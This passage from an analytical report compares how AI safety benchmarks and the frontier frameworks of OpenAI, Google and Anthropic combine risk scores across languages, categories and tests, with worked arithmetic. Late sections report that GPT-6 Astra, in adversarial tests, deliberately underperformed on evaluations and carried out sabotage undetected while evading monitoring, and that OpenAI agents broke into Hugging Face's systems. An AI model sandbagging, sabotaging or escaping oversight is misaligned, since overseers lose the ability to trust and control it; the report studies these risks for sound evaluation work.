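On a public dataset of harmful prompts in 17 languages, the models' averages ranged only from 0.81 to 0.85, and GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language. When results are this even, the choice of rule hardly matters. It matters more on a second dataset, which Ma and colleagues based on national AI rules. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.65 on that dataset when judging responses, but it scored 0.76 in English and 0.55 in Arabic and Hindi. It would pass a threshold of 0.60 on average but fail it in Arabic, Hindi and French, three of the 13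 languages.

The test questions in the last part were based on the EU AI Act, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and Singapore's principles for AI in finance. The next table shows the results for all four parts as percentages.

| Model | Benchmarks | Jailbreaks, average | Multilingual judging | Regulations | Mean of the four | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
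| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 33.4 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 61.8 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 46.0 |

The original summary lists 45.97 as Grok 4.1 Fast's multilingual score, which is also its score for regulations. This report instead uses 61.8, the average of the detailed multilingual results, which moves the model from last place to fourth in the multilingual part.

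Grok 4.1 Fast ranks last by its mean score across the four parts but second by its lowest score. Ranking second doesn't show that it is the second-safest model, because the parts measure different things, and a score of 46 for following regulations isn't equivalent to 46 against jailbreaks. The other four models all score lowest on the jailbreak test because it is the hardest. A worst-case rule with one common threshold makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales. Setting a separate floor for each part avoids this problem.

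### Choosing a model for Norwegian public services

The choice of rule can also change which of two models is picked. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that has to pick a model without a suitable Norwegian safety benchmark. It compares Borealis with Gemma 3 at four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using 36 scenarios about healthcare, language, public services and safety, each run ten times. A single AI model played the user for five turns and then graded the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4.

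The overall score is the mean grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Gautam and colleagues also report a critical rate, the share of conversations graded 0, because a high mean can hide severe failures. These are the differences between the two largest models, in percentage points:

| Scenarios | Borealis's score minus Gemma's | Borealis's critical rate minus Gemma's |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
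| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| All | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis has the better average, mostly because of its scores in healthcare and public services. In the language scenarios its mean score is slightly higher, but it fails critically more often. At 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, Borealis also had the better average and more frequent critical failures in the language scenarios, but its mean language score was slightly lower.

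An agency that chose by mean score would pick Borealis at every size, although at 1 billion parameters its 0.8-point lead is within the variation between runs. If the agency instead required a model to have no more critical failures than its rival in any category, Borealis would qualify only at 4 billion parameters, and Gemma wouldn't qualify at any size.

That stricter rule would be hard to justify on this evidence. The published percentages imply 80 language conversations per model, so Borealis trails by three conversations at 27 billion parameters and two at 12 billion. It leads in public services by twelve conversations out of 100. The breakdown is still useful to an agency that mainly needs the model for language work, because it shows which area to check before buying.

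Neither model did well in absolute terms. The largest Borealis scored 43.7 and passed only 21.7% of the scenarios. Gautam and colleagues warn against treating such scores as a property of the model, since a different judge or simulated user would change them. Of the serious failures that GPT-5 identified, their smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Even a strict rule could pass a dangerous model if it relied on such a judge.

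### AILuminate's single grade

The industry consortium MLCommons has a benchmark that combines results for 12 hazards into one grade. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced it, the overall grade should help people without technical training decide, for example, whether to release or buy a system. Each hazard, from hate speech to weapons of mass destruction, also gets its own grade.

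The overall grade pools the responses to all prompts, so it is a mean in which each hazard counts in proportion to its number of prompts. AILuminate first calculates the percentage of responses that break its rules:

S = unsafe responses / all responses × 100%

It then divides S by the corresponding reference figure, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if it has at most half as many violations as the reference, "Good" up to about one and a half times as many, "Fair" up to three times and "Poor" beyond that. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, violations in 0.1% of responses.

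This method lets low violation rates on some hazards offset a high rate on another. Suppose that every hazard has the same number of prompts and that the reference system breaks the rules in 4% of responses for each. A system that breaks them in 0.8% of responses for eleven hazards and 14% for weapons has an overall rate of 1.9%. It would be graded "Very Good" overall and "Poor" on weapons. The hazard grades would show the problem, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss it.

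Another weakness of relative grades is that they depend on the reference as well as on the system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Mistral Large with an output filter "Good" and Gemma 2 9b "Very Good" in English, but reverses the two grades in French. The models may behave differently in French, or the reference may have changed. As with Hodges and Lehmann's method, relative grades would also need a fixed limit for severe hazards.

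### Newer models and more serious harms

Most of these tests concern everyday harms, such as bad medical advice or defamation, and they often involve a single question from someone with little expertise. A model that gives legal advice without a disclaimer is no closer to helping anyone build a biological weapon. Most of the models are also far less capable than the Claude Fable and Mythos models that Anthropic released in 2026, and the pass marks don't resemble the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The results show that rules can disagree, but not how often the disagreement would change a frontier company's decision.

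*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) comes somewhat closer, because it covers 14 models and includes a category for weapons. It scores responses in four languages, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. Grok 4.3 averaged 0.72 over all categories and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.64, but on weapons Llama scored 0.85 and Grok 0.76. Of these two, only Grok would pass an overall threshold of 0.70 and only Llama would pass a floor of 0.80 for weapons. Claude Haiku 4.5 would pass both, with 0.89 overall and 0.98 on weapons, but it would fail almost any worst-case rule because it scored 0.21 on automated decision-making. Most other models scored below 0.10 in that category.

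The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every category, so they would pass under every rule. Filters in the companies' interfaces had blocked all the prompts before they reached the models. The scores are good evidence that the filters recognise such prompts, but they don't show what the models would do if someone got past the filters, or how many harmless requests the filters would block.

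Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, show similar gaps. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overall safety score of 74.9 but scored only 31.6 for staying within its assigned workspace. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost level overall, at 87.5 and 87.4, but GPT-5.4's lowest category score was 71.0 and Claude's was 73.3. If the rule required at least 72 in every category, Claude would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail.

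*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scores models by risk mechanism and compares the overall mean with the mean of the two weakest mechanisms, a measure much like the average of the worst third described earlier. GLM-4-9B scored 0.61 overall and −0.85 on its two weakest mechanisms, while the larger GLM-4-32B scored 1.31 and 0.15. With a pass mark of zero, both models pass on the overall mean, but only GLM-4-32B passes on its two weakest mechanisms.

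The mix of test cases can matter as much as the rule. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates tasks that an agent can complete safely from tasks where it should stop or intervene. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of the first kind and 26.8% to 40.0% of the second. An agent with rates of 6% and 34% would have an overall rate of 20% on a test with equal numbers of each, but less than 12% if four-fifths of the tasks were of the first kind. With a limit of 15%, the agent would fail the first test and pass the second.

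## Do company frameworks let one risk category offset another?

At OpenAI and Google, a good result in one risk category can't make up for a bad result in another. Each category has its own capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs safeguards against that danger even if it is harmless in every other respect. Anthropic also assesses each danger separately, but it then makes an overall judgement that includes its models' benefits, and its policy doesn't forbid offsetting at that stage. All three companies allow another kind of offset, in that they may consider other companies' weaker safeguards when deciding how much risk to accept.

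### OpenAI's scorecard and its replacement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, including a model's ability to copy itself and do AI research. OpenAI planned to rate each category Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only models that scored High or below.

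OpenAI's framework refers to "a score" but gives no formula for an overall rating, and its sample scorecard has a row for each category and no total. OpenAI explained that its commitments applied as soon as any category became more severe, so the overall rating was in effect the highest category rating. If Low counts as 1 and Critical as 4, a model rated High for cybersecurity and Low in the other three categories averages 1.5, halfway between Low and Medium. A rule based on the mean would allow that model's release, but OpenAI's rule would not.

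OpenAI rates each risk category separately, partly because a model's abilities in different areas may improve at different rates. Separate ratings also let specialists design tests and safeguards for each risk, which reduces the need for broader and more disruptive measures.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still rates each risk category separately, but the list of categories changed. It now has three tracked categories, each with two levels. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its work.

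| Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale itself |
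| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research at a superhuman level, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Security controls |

A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development and halt further development until it has specified safeguards of a suitable standard.

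Separate gates prevent offsetting only if each one is demanding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, preferred its structure to the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. This gap is serious because, if "sufficiently" can mean different things in different categories, the company can be lenient wherever a strict reading would delay a release, which has the same effect as averaging across categories.

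The gates also cover only the listed dangers. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a High rating for persuasion after safeguards would have blocked a release. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, which it studies but doesn't rate as High or Critical.

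OpenAI has a second list of risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The list covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. It reviews the level of risk in each category before accepting the remaining risk, but it hasn't defined levels for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release can address better than testing before release.

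### GPT-6 Astra, Critical in one category

The 2025 framework had its first test at the Critical level in August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model still in development, because it had done so well in internal tests.

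OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and describes the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In tests by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Meeting either of the table's two conditions for Critical would have been enough for that rating.

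Astra's rating for biology and chemistry stayed at High, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. That was lower than its cyber rating, but it did not change the cyber rating or what OpenAI had to do in response, which is how separate thresholds for each category should work.

The gate did cause delays. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The break-in and the early evidence about Astra both contributed to the decision to slow down. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28 and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models covered. Smaller-scale training continued under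 stricter controls.

A Critical rating doesn't forbid a release, either. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after deciding that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the announcement gave none for this test, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set one or, if it did, whether 91.5% was well above it.

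Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have rated Astra again with its safeguards in place, and the new rating would have had to be Medium or lower for release. OpenAI abandoned this method as flawed in the 2025 version, which calls for an assessment of each safeguard instead. Astra is therefore still rated Critical after its release, and no separate rating reflects the judgement that its remaining risk is acceptable.

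OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. In August the company wrote that it would "evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI gave no date, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December, so it is not known how the revised framework will combine risk categories.

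### Google's critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google's framework has two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is the minimum ability a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm. A tracked capability level, which Google introduced in this version, is lower and covers harm that is significant but not severe.

Google has one critical level each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. A model reaches the first AI research level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The tracked levels are for CBRN weapons and for what Google calls stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth and awareness level if it understands its surroundings and can get round basic oversight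 well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it will seriously undermine human control.

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to warn it if a model is nearing that level between full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, Google may respond simply by changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when an easy test has stopped being informative, but it also means Google can change the threshold even though the risk is the same.

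In its final decision, Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached none of the levels. If it has reached one, the company must make the remaining risk from that ability acceptable before releasing the model, and if the level is critical, it must also produce a safety case. Nothing in this procedure lets a low cyber risk offset a high biological one.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, also judges each risk separately. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for danger it considers intolerable. In its 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line. Most had passed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. An average over these risks would have hidden these differences between them.

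### Anthropic's overall judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover known and new chemical and biological weapons. The third covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model. The fourth covers automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks, so the policy has no counterpart to the rating that slowed OpenAI's work on Astra. Anthropic does have cyber safeguards on its products, however, and may add threats to its assessments.

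Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, such as the one from August 2026. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

This last step differs from the procedures at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's policy has no rule for combining the separate assessments, and it does not require a bad result for one threat to prevent a release. Under its wording, Anthropic could decide that a fairly high risk of sabotage is tolerable because the biological risk is low and the benefits are large. It could also decide that several moderate risks are too high when taken together.

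The thresholds have also been less binding since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. For each threshold, the current policy lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay in some situations, such as when a model that has crossed the AI research threshold gives it a clear lead and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

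#### The AI research threshold

For now, Anthropic assesses automated research only in AI itself. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is at least twice as fast as before, the automation of research is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

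"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together equal a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would require roughly an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, since it might not double the rate of progress.

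In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down by the same amount. Its reason was that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. This is offsetting within a single threshold, since an unrelated slowdown can cancel the effect the threshold is meant to detect. The choice is reasonable if the only worry is runaway progress, but less reassuring if the slowdown is temporary, because the full acceleration would appear when it ended.

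In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold as a company, although it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. Both can be true because the second case concerns the pace of progress, not the ability of any one model. The difference matters because, under version 3.4, outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is automatic only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold.

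### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Categories | How the verdicts combine | Rule on languages | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Separate gates; the highest rating counts | None | Company leadership; the board can overrule it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Separate gates | None | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule it |
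| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Separate gates | None | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Separate assessments, then an overall judgement of risks and benefits | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust |

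None of these documents has a rule on languages. OpenAI comes closest in a 2025 appendix of examples, which suggests showing that safeguards deal with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. A language in which the model refuses less could count as one of those vectors, but nothing obliges OpenAI to look for one.

The last column limits what the other columns can achieve. In every framework, the people who decide whether a model has passed a gate work for the company that wants to release it, and at OpenAI the leadership can decide without its safety group. These people can't openly cancel a High rating in one category with a good result in another, but they can decide that the safeguards in the bad category are sufficient. (How a company gets from many tests to one verdict within a category is a separate matter, and it leaves similar room for judgement.)

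### Offsetting with other companies' safeguards

All three companies consider marginal risk, which is the risk their model would add to what already exists. Suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe is already 2.9% because of weakly protected models from other developers, and one more release would raise it to 3.0%. The new model would add only 0.1 percentage points, so it could pass a 1% limit on added risk even though the total would be three times that limit.

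Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors that can make a risk acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk from releasing its own model probably low. It applies similar reasoning to protecting model weights from theft, and may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

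OpenAI sets more conditions. To lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing this. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

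The argument for counting marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally capable one. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten companies each added 0.1 points in turn, the total would rise by a full point without any of them exceeding the limit. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay ahead of the other developer's, which slows this process because the weakest safeguards can't simply become the standard. Google's clause has no such requirement, though the company warns that some safeguards achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them.

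### Do small risks add up?

Separate gates have a weakness that an overall judgement could correct. If a model creates five independent risks of catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.9%, it passes a limit of 1% in every category. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵ = 4.4%

The figures are invented, since none of the capability thresholds described above is a probability, but the companies' procedures do have this gap. Google deems a model acceptable if it reaches no critical or tracked level, even if it is just below every one.

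The way a company divides its categories makes this worse. A combined risk of 1.6% from chemical and biological weapons would fail a 1% limit, but if the company split it into two categories of equal risk, each would be about 0.8% and both would pass. A company can therefore hide a failure by splitting categories when it measures probabilities of harm, just as it can by merging slices when it measures refusal rates.

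One reply is to set a second limit, on the total. Consider three invented models, a limit of 1% for each category and a limit of 3% for the chance of at least one catastrophe:

| Model | Risk in each of five categories | Chance of at least one | Each at most 1% | Total at most 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9% in all five | 4.4% | pass | fail |
| E | 2.5% in one, 0.1% in the other four | 2.9% | fail | pass |
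| F | 0.5% in all five | 2.5% | pass | pass |

The two limits catch different models. A limit on the total alone would let E's low risks in four categories offset its high risk in the fifth. The adding-up objection is therefore a good reason to add a limit on the total, but not to remove the separate gates.

A company could also divide the total limit among the categories in advance. Five limits of 0.6% guarantee a total risk of at most 3%, because the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. This method is simple but stricter than necessary. A model with a risk of 0.8% in one category and 0.1% in each of the others would fail, even though its total risk is about 1.2%. The company could set higher limits for categories where risk is harder to reduce, as long as it did so before seeing the results, because adjusting the limits afterwards would let one category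 offset another.

#### What if the risks aren't independent?

The 4.4% figure is correct only if the five catastrophes are independent, which is unlikely. The same jailbreak might work for both biology and cyberattacks, and the same groups might attempt both. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.9% if all five could only happen together, and 4.5% if no two could happen together.

Overlap makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of catastrophes. That number is 5 × 0.009 = 0.045 however much the risks overlap, because with more overlap, catastrophes occur on fewer occasions but more occur together. A company that cares about expected harm should therefore add up the risks even if it believes they have a common cause.

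#### Can anyone calculate the total?

A more practical reply is that companies don't know these probabilities, and nobody can add "High" in biology to "High" in cybersecurity. A total would look more precise than it is, and one badly wrong estimate could dominate it.

This reply is partly right, but companies already make rough estimates of this kind. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's 2025 framework also uses one definition of severe harm for all categories, so the chances of exceeding it would be in a common unit. Even ranges would help. If the risk in each of five categories were between 0.1% and 0.9%, the expected number of catastrophes would be between 0.005 and 0.045, and the company would at least have to consider whether the upper end was acceptable.

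Anthropic's overall assessment allows this reasoning without requiring numbers. But a company could use such an assessment either to check accumulated risks or to excuse a bad result in one category. It could remove that ambiguity by using the overall judgement to block a release that has passed every gate, but never to permit one that has failed a gate.

Risks add up across models as well as categories. If a company releases four models, each with an independent 0.9% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.6%. OpenAI assesses the remaining risk of each proposed deployment, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly available models together. Anthropic's approach is better suited to estimating total risk. The total may be lower than 3.6% if the four models are similar and would all attract the same attackers.

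### When an ability in one category raises the risk in another

Adding category scores assumes that the risk in each category doesn't depend on what the model can do in the others. This is often false. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped the risks partly for convenience. The 2025 version of its framework gives the example of a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods. Such a model might get past the systems that confine and monitor it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks.

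The effect can be large. Suppose that each of four other risks is 0.9% while monitoring works and 5% if it fails, and that the model has a 10% chance of disabling the monitoring. Each risk is then:

0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.31%

All four risks would now exceed a 1% limit, although each seemed to pass when specialists assumed that the monitoring worked. Separate limits would still reveal the problem if the specialists for each category considered the model's other abilities. The mistake would be estimating the risks separately, which often happens with separate limits because different teams assess different categories.

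The frameworks deal with a few such combinations by letting one ability trigger requirements elsewhere. For example, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category and can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must also account for that ability. Google calls AI research a cross-cutting risk factor because it could increase the dangers of both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic has a similar reason for its AI research threshold, since rapid progress could make all the other threats in its framework develop very quickly.

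Listing combinations in advance has limits, because OpenAI's three tracked and five research categories already make 28 pairs, and some dangers may require three abilities at once. An overall assessment is more likely than a list to reveal an unexpected combination, if the assessors look for one.

Astra provides some evidence that interactions between risk categories deserve attention. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. These were adversarial tests, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But its ability to avoid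 detection could weaken the monitoring that OpenAI relies on for a Critical cyber model and make low scores in other categories less trustworthy.

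## How do many tests become one verdict within a risk category?

A company that judges biology and cybersecurity separately still has to combine many biology tests into one verdict. Reassuring results on some of those tests can offset worrying results on others, and this can go unnoticed because the list of category verdicts will show only that biology passed.

These sets of tests can be large. Anthropic used ten kinds of evidence on weapons for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, from trials with human participants to knowledge questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared what eight companies had disclosed about testing models they released that year. OpenAI listed six groups of biology tests for GPT-5. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no tests of dangerous cyber abilities, so outsiders had no verdict to examine.

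### Ways of combining tests

Most methods start with a cut-off on each test, which can be based on human performance or on existing software. Anthropic has used both kinds in its tests for CB-2, its threshold for new types of weapon. In a test that involves predicting and designing RNA sequences, the cut-off was the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. In another, it was the score of a published protein model used without adjustment.

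A cut-off determines the result of one test but not the verdict for the whole category. A company can take a closer look whenever a model crosses the cut-off on any single test, as Google did with its alert thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one of Google's two cyber levels in 2025, but Google judged that it had reached neither level. Alert thresholds can be very sensitive because a false alarm only creates extra work, but reviewers can wrongly dismiss a true alarm.

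Another option is to require several alarms. Suppose six tests each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, but the chance of at least two is only 3%. However, if only one of the six tests covers the dangerous ability, the company will ignore that test's alarm.

Finally, experts can weigh all the evidence together. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers' risk estimates are more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering, and when developers do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts.

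These methods can give different verdicts on the same model. If the two long virology tasks are counted separately, Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded three of Anthropic's four marks for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. It would cross the threshold under a rule that requires a model to exceed one, two or three marks, but not under one that requires all four.

When a test contains both easy and hard tasks, the average also depends on how many of each there are. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests sorting the tasks by difficulty and finding where the success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds at 100%, 95%, 60%, 12% and 0% of tasks at five levels of difficulty. Its average is 53%, but with a 10% cut-off its capability level is 4. If the testers added more easy tasks, the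 average would rise but the level would stay the same. The level still depends on the cut-off, and at 50% it would be 3.

### Steps and routes

The right way to combine tests depends on how the abilities they measure fit together in an attack, which is what a threat model describes. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, all of them necessary, and a model succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.63, which looks alarming. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is much lower:

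0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

Even if the steps aren't independent, the chance of completing the task can't exceed 0.1, the success rate of the weakest step, so an average would overstate the danger.

Now suppose there are two alternative routes to the same harm, and the model succeeds with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.45, but an attacker who knows which route works better will take it and succeed with a probability of 0.7. This time the average understates the danger. (An attacker who can try both routes will do better still, for the same reason that repeated attempts at one task help.)

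Most threats combine the two patterns. In the next example, the first route requires abilities W, X and Y, and the second requires W and Z. The current model's success rates are 0.9 for W, 0.9 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.6 for Z. The other two rows show what happens if one ability improves.

| Model | Average of the four abilities | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.625 | 0.081 | 0.54 |
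| Y rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.405 | 0.54 |
| Z rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.081 | 0.72 |

The improvement in Y raises the average most but makes the best route no more likely to succeed. The improvement in Z raises the average by half as much, but the best route becomes a third more likely to succeed.

Irregular recommends the same structure. It describes each threat as several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. For example, a model that can only write targeted phishing messages doesn't threaten a large corporate network by itself. The risk is much greater if the model also has basic knowledge of how to exploit flaws and move from one computer to another. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity partly follows this pattern, since meeting either of two conditions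 is enough.

Anthropic's DNA test fits the pattern less well. Requiring a design to meet all five criteria makes sense if failing any one would make it useless, but requiring success on all ten pathogens doesn't, because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't work. Guarding against such errors could justify requiring two or three successes, but hardly ten.

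#### When someone else can complete the weak step

A step the model does badly limits the danger only if the attacker has no other way to complete it. Suppose the model's success rates are again 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, but the attacker is a trained specialist who, working alone, has a 0.8 chance of completing the third step and a 0.3 chance of completing each of the others. Without the model, the chance of completing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072. With the model's help on the first two steps, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, nine times as high. Test results that are reassuring for a threat model about novices could therefore be alarming for one about specialists.

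Test errors also matter more under some rules than others. If poor elicitation makes a true success rate of 0.6 on the third step look like 0.1, the estimate for the model working alone will be 0.081 when it should be 0.486. A company that clears a model because of one weak step should therefore test that step especially hard. With alternative routes, the main concern is an inflated score, because one wrong result can put the whole category over its threshold.

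### GPT-4o's persuasion rating

OpenAI had to combine conflicting results in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), when its framework still covered persuasion. It tested whether articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics more than articles by professional writers did. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the human writers in three of twelve cases, but not in aggregate. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion through text slightly above the line between Low and Medium, and through voice as Low.

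Persuasion as a whole was rated Medium, the higher of its text and voice ratings. Taking the higher rating is right if text and voice are alternatives, because a propagandist can choose whichever works better. An average would have hidden the result for text. The other three categories were rated Low, so persuasion alone made the overall rating Medium, which still allowed release.

The three cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model exactly as persuasive as the writers would have come out ahead in about six of the twelve by chance. But a Medium rating required only that the model be about as persuasive as typical human-written content, not more persuasive than professionals. OpenAI was reasonable to read the mixed results cautiously, and doing so had little downside because the rating didn't prevent the release.

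### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

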